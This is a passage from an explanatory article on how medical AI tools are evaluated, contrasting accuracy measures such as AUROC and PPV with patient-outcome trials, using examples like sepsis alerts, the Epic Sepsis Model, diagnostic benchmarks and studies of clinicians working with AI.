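# Clinical efficacy and technical performance in the evaluation of medical AI, and the limits of drug-style randomised trials

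## What counts as success for a medical AI tool

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from health data and applies them to patient care. It can estimate a patient's risk of illness, mark a suspicious spot on a scan or draft a clinical note. Hospitals and regulators mainly judge it either by checking its outputs against a reference answer, such as an expert's diagnosis, or by comparing the health of patients whose clinicians had the tool with that of patients whose clinicians did not. The two methods often give different results, because several things must happen after a correct output before a patient's health improves.

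One example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals and, as the trade news site MedTech Dive notes, is easy to miss because fever and confusion are common in other conditions. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis alert from Bayesian Health, a spin-off of Johns Hopkins University. The clearance document, FDA (2026), describes software that reads 115 items in a patient's electronic record, including laboratory results, vital signs, medications and the complaint that brought the patient to the emergency department. The software makes a new prediction within an hour of new data arriving. If the predicted risk passes a threshold, the record displays "Sepsis Risk High".

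The flag does not order treatment, and its labelling includes a warning that staff should not rely on it alone. Scientific American described the same arrangement in TREWS, the Johns Hopkins research system behind the product. A doctor or nurse who opens the record sees a note that the patient is at risk, with a list of reasons, and decides what to do.

A sepsis alert can be judged on whether it is right and on whether patients do better because of it. The clinical study in the FDA document tests only whether the alert is right, so it doesn't show whether the alert saved any lives. A computer program first set aside the hospital stays that showed no sign of infection and organ dysfunction. Physicians then read the records of the remaining stays, after the fact, and judged which patients had had sepsis and when it began. The company counted a septic stay as a success for the alert if a flag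 had appeared within 24 hours of onset, even if the flag came some hours after onset and a doctor had already started antibiotics.

### The basic terms

Technical performance is how well a tool's outputs match a reference answer on a set of cases, regardless of what happens to the patients afterwards. The US FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), states that evidence that a test is sensitive and precise validates its technical performance but not its usefulness. The same limit applies to the scores AI developers report most often. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, points out that the AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, does not show whether acting on the ranking helps them.

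A patient outcome is something that matters directly to the patient, such as death, illness, disability or quality of life. The working group describes it as how a person "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate endpoint stands in for a patient outcome in a trial, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to collect. For the sepsis alert, the time until the first dose of antibiotics would be a surrogate for survival.

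Some surrogates are more trustworthy than others. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a surrogate "validated" when clinical data give strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit, "reasonably likely" when the rationale is strong but those data are missing, and a "candidate" while researchers are still evaluating it. In US regulation, a validated surrogate is almost always a biomarker, a measured characteristic of the body. Time to antibiotics measures what staff did, so a trial that relied on it would need separate evidence that faster antibiotics save lives in the patients concerned.

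Clinical efficacy is a tool's effect on patients' health under controlled conditions, compared with not using it. Clinical effectiveness is the same effect in routine care. *Tempering implementation optimism*, a 2025 paper on how interventions move from trials into practice, summarises efficacy as "can it work?" and effectiveness as "does it work in practice?" The *Glossary* published by NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, defines each as a benefit relative to doing nothing or to another type of care.

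An efficacy trial of the sepsis alert might take place in one teaching hospital, with trained nurses assigned to answer every flag within minutes. An effectiveness trial would leave the flags to the usual staff on shift. The distinction goes back to 1967, when Schwartz and Lellouch separated "explanatory" from "pragmatic" trials. In practice it is a matter of degree, and Singer and Vincent (2026), in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, describe a tool that scores a trial on nine features, from the choice of patients to the strictness of the protocol, each from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). They also warn that a trial can be too pragmatic. If busy staff do not deliver the intervention properly, the two groups receive much the same care, and a finding of no difference is hard to interpret. Similarly, if nurses mostly ignored the sepsis alert, the trial would give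 a fair picture of its effect in that hospital but leave open what it could do elsewhere.

The meanings of these terms vary across the literature. The FDA document describes the aim of its clinical study as evaluating the device's "efficacy", although the study measured agreement with physicians' judgements, which is technical performance. "Clinical utility" is even looser, since under the working group's definition a product can have it by improving health or merely by providing useful information about a diagnosis.

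### Why a comparison group is necessary

Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert in January, and a smaller share of its sepsis patients die that year than the year before. The alert may have lowered the death rate, but the winter's infections may have been milder, or the hospital may have hired more nurses.

The alert can also lower the recorded death rate without preventing any deaths, by changing which patients are counted. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 recognised sepsis patients died in the earlier year, a rate of 20%. With the alert, staff also recognise 250 patients with mild sepsis, whom they would previously have recorded under another diagnosis. Ten of these patients die, the same number as would have died without the alert. If deaths among the other 1,000 stay the same, the death rate among recognised sepsis patients falls to 210 in 1,250, or 16.8%.

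A hospital that tracks deaths and length of stay after installing a model gets useful warning of problems, but it cannot attribute a change to the model because it has no comparator to show what would have happened without it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the dividing line between monitoring and evidence of cause. Comparing patients whose flags doctors answered at once with patients whose flags waited is not safe either. Doctors may respond fastest to the most obviously ill patients, or on the wards with the most staff, and those patients' chances of a good outcome would differ however quickly doctors responded.

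In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), as NICE describes it, researchers randomly assign people to two or more groups. The experimental group receives the intervention, while the control group receives an alternative, a dummy version or nothing. The researchers follow the groups over time, measure outcomes at set points and test the difference statistically.

Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome if the staff have the alert, and Y(0) the same patient's outcome if they do not. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. A trial instead estimates the average effect over all the patients, which is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). It uses the group with the alert to estimate the first mean and the group without it to estimate the second. This works only if the groups were alike to begin with. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote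 (2021) note that if the patients who get a treatment tend to be younger, healthier or richer, the treatment looks better than it is. Random assignment makes such factors statistically independent of a patient's group, whether or not the researchers know about them. Genin and Grote find that this reasoning carries over to AI fairly directly, since patients who receive AI-assisted care are then no more likely to start with an advantage than patients who receive ordinary care.

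A randomised trial can still mislead. In the example of the 250 mild cases, a trial that counted deaths only among patients labelled septic would go wrong in the same way, because the alert affects who gets the label. The trial has to count deaths among everyone it randomised. Randomisation also cannot ensure that the endpoint is a good one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries cut the time staff spend on documentation. That trial shows a gain in efficiency, but not whether the summaries leave out something that later harms a patient. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to choose a measure that would detect such omissions.

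### Six levels of efficacy

Medical imaging faced this problem well before AI did. A new scanner may produce sharper pictures without making anybody healthier. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the evidence in six levels, from image quality to value for society. They use "efficacy" for all six levels, so their term is much broader than clinical efficacy as defined above, which belongs at level 5. The table applies each level to the sepsis alert.

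| Level | Subject of the evidence | What success would mean for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Quality of the image or, for software, reliable operation | The alert receives the record data, runs on time and copes with missing laboratory values |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity | Flags appear for patients who have sepsis or soon will, and seldom for others |
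| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Change in the clinician's judgement | A doctor who had put a fever down to a minor infection now suspects sepsis |
| 4. Treatment | Change in the plan for the patient | The doctor orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics sooner |
| 5. Patient outcome | Change in the patient's health | Fewer patients die or leave hospital with damaged organs |
| 6. Value to society | Costs and benefits overall | The gain in health justifies the licence fee, the staff time and the unneeded antibiotics |

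Fryback and Thornbury hold that success at each level is logically necessary for success at the levels above it, but never sufficient. An accurate sepsis alert fails at level 3 if the doctor already suspected sepsis, and at level 4 if it leads the doctor to suspect sepsis but the patient is already on the right antibiotic. The claim that each level is necessary is a little too strong for alerts. A mistaken alert may bring a nurse to the bedside, where she notices internal bleeding, and the patient then benefits from an output that an accuracy study would count as an error. Accidental benefits like this are a poor reason to buy software, however, and the hierarchy has held up well as a guide to the order in which to look for evidence.

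The testing in the FDA document mainly covers the lowest levels in the table. The company altered the inputs and simulated missing ones (level 1), and it compared flags with physicians' judgements (level 2). It also tested whether users could understand and operate the alert, which is a precondition for level 3 but does not show that a diagnosis changed. This focus on the lower levels is usual for diagnostics. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 article on tests for infectious diseases, notes that studies for FDA submissions concentrate on levels 1 and 2. Insurers may want more evidence before they pay. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main public insurance programmes in the United States, uses the hierarchy among other frameworks when it decides what to cover.

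Researchers have since adapted the scheme to AI. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, attach typical measures to each level, such as a radiologist's performance with and without the software at level 3, and changes in treatment or follow-up examinations at level 4. Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, add a seventh level, local efficacy, for whether the earlier findings hold in a particular hospital with its own patients, computers and routines. They also match study designs to levels. An RCT can measure a change in diagnosis, in treatment or in patients' health, so readers who are told that a tool "succeeded in a randomised trial" need to know which of these it measured before they can tell whether any patient was better off.

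Not every tool needs evidence at every level. Van Leeuwen and colleagues see no general answer to how much evidence is enough. If software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, accuracy may be enough, and a large clinical study would mostly raise the price. This argument seems right where doctors already know what to do with the measurement and the software does not change how often they take it. It does not apply to the sepsis alert, which gives staff new information about patients whom nobody may have suspected of having sepsis.

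### An effect that passes through other people

A doctor has to prescribe a drug and the patient has to take it, but after that the chemistry proceeds regardless of what the doctor thinks. A sepsis alert does nothing for a patient until somebody reads it and acts differently. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the basic difference between AI and drugs or most devices, because the software exists to affect human decisions and its value depends on what users perceive, understand and then do. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) says that "AI is not a pill" and notes that most surgical AI acts on the way a team delivers care, not on the patient directly. In this respect medical AI is more like a blood test or a scan than a medicine, which is why a hierarchy from imaging fits it.

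Some invented numbers show how much the human steps matter. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, an alert flags 800 in time. Staff are already treating 300 of those. Of the other 500, staff act on the flag in half, or 250 patients, and earlier treatment saves one in 25 of them. The alert has prevented ten deaths. If engineers now improve it so that it flags 900 patients, and the other proportions stay the same, it prevents about 11. If the hospital instead persuades staff to act on every flag that brings them news, the original alert prevents 20. (The sum leaves out false alarms, which cost attention and lead to needless treatment.)

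Most medical AI tools should be tested by comparing clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who do not, as Park and colleagues recommend, rather than by comparing the software with doctors. Genin and Grote agree, because a typical diagnostic system will serve as a second reader for a clinician who is unsure, and a hospital would learn little about that use from a head-to-head comparison. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that a favourable trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that was tested, rather than the model alone, since the benefit may have depended on specialists who were there to correct the software's mistakes.

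Different kinds of tool give the clinician different things to work with. Predictive models, such as the sepsis alert, turn data from the record into a risk score or the probability of an event. Image readers classify, measure or mark up scans, photographs or endoscopy video, and the clinician can usually look at the same images and disagree. Large language models produce text, such as a summary of a patient's history or a list of possible diagnoses. Fosset and colleagues point out that the wording these models produce can vary between identical queries, which makes it hard to specify the intervention exactly in a trial protocol.

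These kinds increasingly overlap. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe multimodal systems, which combine images with text and other data, and agentic systems, which carry out several steps in a row, such as retrieving evidence and selecting the next test. An agentic system may not produce a single output for a clinician to accept or reject, so an evaluation has to cover the whole sequence, including the points where a person can step in.

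## What accuracy scores measure and what they leave out

To measure the technical performance of a tool that either gives an alert or doesn't, researchers sort patients into four groups. A true positive (TP) has the condition and sets off an alert, while a false positive (FP) sets one off without having the condition. A false negative has the condition but sets off no alert, and a true negative neither has the condition nor sets off an alert. Most accuracy measures are ratios calculated from the number of patients in each group.

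### One alert, six measures

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a prevalence of 5%. A yes-or-no alert with a sensitivity of 80% catches 40 of the 50 and misses 10. With a specificity of 90%, it stays silent for 855 of the 950 patients without the condition and goes off for the other 95. Staff therefore receive 135 alerts, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
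|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of the patients with the condition does the alert catch? | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Specificity | What share of the patients without the condition does the alert leave alone? | 855 of 950, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | If the alert goes off, how likely is the patient to have the condition? | 40 of 135, or 30% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | If the alert stays silent, how likely is the patient to be free of the condition? | 855 of 865, or 99% |
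| AUROC | How often does a random patient with the condition score higher than a random patient without it? | 0.85 |
| Calibration | Do the predicted risks match the rates at which the condition occurs? | Not applicable, since the alert gives no risks |

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is uncommon. The alert classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but software that never went off would classify 950 correctly.

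A nurse who sees an alarm mainly wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends heavily on prevalence. On a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would give 160 true and 80 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so two thirds of its alarms would be right. At a prevalence of 1%, it would give eight true alarms and 99 false ones. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a PPV measured elsewhere, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They often change too, because some hospitals see sicker patients than others.

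Most predictive models produce a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients who have the condition but also flags more who do not. The AUROC summarises how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds, from 0.5 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. (For a yes-or-no alert, with ties counted as half, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity.) The AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it depends on neither the threshold nor the prevalence, but this also means a ward cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

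The AUROC also ignores the size of the predicted risks. If a programming error halved every patient's predicted risk, the order of the patients would not change, and neither would the AUROC, but a patient with a 20% risk would appear to have a 10% risk. A calibration check would catch the error, since about 20 in 100 of the patients marked "10%" would have the condition. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every patient in the example a 5% risk would match the overall rate without distinguishing between any of them. But a doctor who has to act on a predicted risk needs it to match how often such patients have the condition. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that safe decisions depend on calibration more than on accuracy, and that most benchmarks nevertheless report an average accuracy or a win rate.

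### Net benefit

None of these measures weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Net benefit does, by means of a threshold p, the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition and H the harm of treating one who does not. At that risk the expected benefit equals the expected harm, so pB = (1 − p)H, and the weight p/(1 − p) equals H/B. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk accepts nine needless treatments for each useful one, and so counts each false positive as one ninth of a true positive.

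For the alert above, the net benefit at p = 10% is 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.029. The alert is therefore as useful as one that found 29 ill patients in every 1,000 without any false alarms. At p = 30%, the weight rises to 3/7, and the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 × 3/7, which is very slightly below zero because the harm from needless treatments now cancels out the benefit of the useful ones.

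Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody has a net benefit of −0.056 at p = 10%, much worse than using the alert. The alert has a higher net benefit than either policy whenever p is between about 1.2%, the risk among patients it doesn't flag, and 29.6%, its PPV.

The right value of p depends on what staff do when the alert goes off. A nurse's visit to the bedside takes a few minutes and may be worthwhile at a risk of 3%. A course of strong antibiotics can have serious side effects, so it may be justified only at a much higher risk.

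Researchers often calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers*, a paper on a model for patients who already have sepsis, uses it to evaluate "clinical utility". That term is too strong. The formula counts each true positive as a gain, which assumes that staff will act on the output, that they would not have acted without it, and that the treatment works. It uses no data comparing how patients fared with and without the tool.

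### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had evaluated it adequately. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes during each stay. The researchers identified sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%), using either national surveillance criteria or diagnostic codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

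The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients (67%). It therefore caught 843, a sensitivity of 33%, and about 12% of its alerts were correct. The formula above gives a net benefit of only 0.004 at p = 10%, and zero at about p = 12%.

Later accounts disagree about a second 7% figure in the study. Fosset and colleagues write that the model identified only 7% of sepsis cases, and attribute this to a decline in performance over time. The original paper reports that the model identified 33% of cases. The 7% is the share of sepsis patients, 183 in all, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The 2021 figures cover a single period of about ten months, so they do not measure a decline.

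The 183 patients are a better guide than the AUROC to what the alert could add, because in the other 660 septic stays it flagged, staff had given timely antibiotics anyway. If only the 183 count as gains, the net benefit at p = 10% falls from 0.004 to about −0.013.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the study because the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more septic patients than the 67% missed in the study, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a before-and-after study of about 11,500 patients, with no control group, that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

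The disagreement about what counts as sepsis was more substantial. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the Michigan team as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team compared the tool's predictions with a different reference answer, so it got a different score.

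Other hospitals also got results below Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations with widely varying AUROCs, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

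Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it beforehand. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The new version was better at every site. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

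The four sites also show that the AUROC is a poor guide to how much work an alert creates. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of septic patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 and 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis because the condition was over three times as common there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its septic patients.

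PPV also depends on what counts as one prediction, and the PPVs above treat a whole hospital encounter as one. When Wong, Currey and colleagues instead scored each prediction, made every 15 minutes, on whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

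Two features of the study may have made the model look more accurate than it was. First, the study counted patients as septic only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out septic patients whom nobody treated, the ones an alert might help most. Second, the alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of those orders. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not design the study to measure deaths.

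### Exam questions and simulated cases

Developers test large language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Many early medical benchmarks used multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. These questions test whether a model can recall medical knowledge and apply it to a short written case in which somebody has already selected the relevant facts. They do not test whether it can summarise a messy record or notice that a patient has left something out.

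Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5 percent of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. In the same article, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that exam questions became popular partly because they are easy to download and run, but that they are a poor indicator of performance even for human doctors. Kaul and Khurshid say the older exam sets have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models.

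Simulated cases are a more demanding test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a one-step quiz can hide serious faults, such as ordering tests indiscriminately or settling on a diagnosis too early. The team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark, SDBench. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis.

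A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If somebody orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. An earlier version replied "Not Available", which revealed that the test was not part of the published case. A second language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's care would be largely the same. The benchmark also estimates the cost of the visits and tests.

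Microsoft built a system for this task, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In the 2025 preprint, the panel mainly reduced costs. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases without the panel, at an estimated $7,850 per case, and in 79.9% with it, at $2,397.

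The study, published in *Science* in October 2026, has the best results so far for AI in simulated diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the very hard journal cases, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for the physicians. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the journal cases, and relays the news site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams.

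Even a much narrower lead would be impressive, but the patients were simulated. Every journal case has a diagnosis interesting enough to publish, whereas many people in an ordinary clinic have minor complaints that pass without treatment. SDBench therefore cannot show how often the system would pursue a rare disease that a patient does not have. The invented test results are another weakness, because the Gatekeeper is given the final diagnosis and makes its results consistent with the case, while real results can be late, borderline or wrong. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found only eight potentially problematic ones, and none that leaked the diagnosis, so the simulation appears to be carefully made, though its results may still be more orderly than those in a hospital.

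The Gatekeeper also answers questions in clinical language, like that of a medical record. A real patient may be confused, refuse a biopsy or get worse while waiting for a scan. Each simulated case ends with a diagnosis, before any treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

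### Benchmarks that rely on expert opinion

SDBench at least takes its correct answers from diagnoses in published cases. Many benchmarks take theirs from clinicians' opinions or treatment guidelines, which Kaul and Khurshid argue is a fundamental flaw when the question is about treatment. From a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they examined the 789 that nominally dealt with treatment. Of these, 702 (89%) used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that drew on what had happened to real patients.

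Kaul and Khurshid's most telling example is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which clinicians write the criteria for a good answer and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets them. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of clinicians and reported "clinician-level agreement". Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 examples in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The two clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of these examples, and all three gave the same verdict in 66%.

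Without another source of truth, we cannot tell from the data who was right in the remaining 34%. Even if every unanimous verdict was correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. Agreement with clinicians therefore cannot establish whether GPT-4.1 is a good or bad grader.

Guidelines pose a different problem because they describe typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure whose legs had swollen as a side effect of diltiazem. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, but the furosemide was lowering her potassium. OpenEvidence, an AI service that draws on medical literature and guidelines, proposed a higher dose of furosemide. Her physician had instead replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. A benchmark that rewarded adherence to guidelines could have favoured the worse plan. However, one patient's improvement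 is weak evidence that her physician's plan caused it, and the same caution applies to any benchmark built from individual case reports.

Clinicians may also rely on guidelines more when they write benchmarks than when they treat patients. In HealthBench Professional, a later version for medical professionals, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. Large studies of actual practice found that clinicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that poor care explains part of that gap, but part may be sensible adjustment to the patient.

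One recommendation is to test models on whether they can predict the results of past randomised trials. For questions about treatment, those results would be a better reference answer than expert opinion, though this would still be a test of technical performance. Expert opinion also has practical value, because hospitals will expect a tool to follow guidelines, and people are the right judges of whether an answer is kind or clear.

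### The case for accuracy studies

The main argument for accuracy studies is that they are cheap and fast. Wong, Currey and colleagues analysed their 227,091 encounters in about four weeks, using scores and records the hospitals had already collected. Ethics boards waived individual consent because the risk to patients was minimal. A randomised trial often takes several years from design to publication. Accuracy studies are also easy to repeat, which matters for software that changes often. The same team could run both versions of the Epic model on the same patients, and another hospital could do the same with its own records before choosing a threshold.

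Accuracy scores are also useful for screening out bad tools, because they can show the most a tool could help. At the threshold tested in Michigan, the first Epic model could have brought timely antibiotics to at most 183 of 2,552 septic patients who would not otherwise have received them in time, however diligently staff responded. A hospital could reasonably have rejected the model on that basis, without running a trial that exposed anyone to thousands of false alarms.

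A high accuracy score is weak evidence that a tool will help patients. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that technical metrics often fail to predict clinical impact, and that an accurate model can even cause harm. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate but stop being useful, for instance because staff no longer act on its alerts. A hospital could not detect this from the AUROC and would have to check how staff respond to alerts.

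## How clinicians, patients and clinic conditions change a tool's effect

The earlier calculation for the sepsis alert included the patients the alert helped but left out any whom a wrong output might harm. A tool helps when a clinician who would have been wrong adopts its correct advice and the changed decision matters to the patient. It does harm when a clinician who would have been right adopts its wrong advice.

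### The chain in numbers

The figures in this table are illustrative and describe 1,000 patients. For the other 920, the tool's output changes nothing.

| | Tool right, clinician would have been wrong | Tool wrong, clinician would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 20 |
| Share in which the clinician adopts the advice | 40% | 20% |
| Decisions changed | 24 for the better | 4 for the worse |
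| Outcomes changed, at one in ten | 2.4 better | 0.4 worse |

The net gain, h × (C × a − M × b), is 2 patients. Here C is the number of catches, a is the rate at which clinicians adopt them, M is the number of misleading outputs, b is the rate at which clinicians adopt those, and h is the share of changed decisions that alter the outcome.

Suppose the clinicians alone would have been right about 850 of the 1,000 patients. The tool is then right about 890 (850 − 20 + 60), and the clinicians with the tool about 870 (850 + 24 − 4). A second tool might also be right about 890 patients, but with 100 catches and 60 misleading outputs. At the same adoption rates, it would improve 40 decisions and worsen 12, a net gain of 28 patients. The two tools are equally accurate, but the second is right more often where clinicians are wrong.

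If clinicians accepted every output, the first tool would help 4 patients on balance. They could raise this to 6 only by accepting all the good advice and rejecting all the bad, so their oversight is most useful when they can tell good advice from bad. The calculation also assumes that changes for the worse alter the outcome as often as changes for the better. If changes for the worse were six times as likely to do so, the net gain would be zero.

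### Novices, experts and the display

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions online. Just over half were certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Participants chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from a neural network. When the screen showed the network's probability for each diagnosis, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

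The same network did not measurably help participants when the screen showed only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar images with known diagnoses. Participants took 16.5 seconds on average with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they tended to ignore the images over time. An accuracy study of the network would have missed these differences because only the display had changed.

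The least experienced participants changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, and experts in 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points when they had been unsure of their first diagnosis, but nothing measurable when they had been confident, because their confident diagnoses were usually already right. Overall, experience correlated only weakly with gain (−0.18), so years of practice would poorly predict how much a particular doctor benefits. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial in bowel examinations, also found a measurable benefit for junior doctors, although the centres' overall detection rate was already high and did not significantly improve.

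Tschandl and colleagues also ran a small test of treatment decisions. Dermatologists reconsidered suspicious lesions that they had earlier managed face to face, without knowing that the patients had been theirs. With the network's probabilities, they switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no increase in mistaken switches for malignant ones. The switches for benign lesions would have spared patients needless operations, but nobody acted on them, and a test this small could easily miss a rare case of a cancer being left in place.

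### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when the recommendation is wrong. Tschandl and colleagues tested for it by taking cases where the network ranked the correct diagnosis first and switching the probabilities so that a random wrong one ranked first instead. The 155 participants had a median gain in accuracy of 9.5% with the genuine output and a median loss of 6.3% with the faulty output. Every experience group was susceptible, including the experts. The participants were judging images on a website, with no patient in front of them, so doctors in a clinic might be more careful, though they might also be busier.

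How often people follow a tool's advice also changes as they gain experience with it. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model a decision-maker who sometimes follows advice she disagrees with. The probability that she does so rises with the share of past cases in which she saw advice. It falls as the tool flags more cases, because she can respond to only so many, and as she sees it make more mistakes. Raji and Liu illustrate the model with a simulation based on a trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court, so it doesn't show how large these effects would be on a hospital ward.

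Still, the model shows why a hospital should not treat the 40% adoption rate in the table as a fixed property of the tool. Suppose the hospital lowers the alert threshold and catches rise from 60 to 80. If the extra alerts reduce adoption from 40% to 30%, staff still change only 24 decisions for the better, so the tool is more sensitive but helps no more patients.

### Faster diagnoses that were no more accurate

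The ALLIANCE trial, reported in September 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model built for medical use that already had European certification. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with or without it. The cases came from published reports, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced on the website Syfrah.

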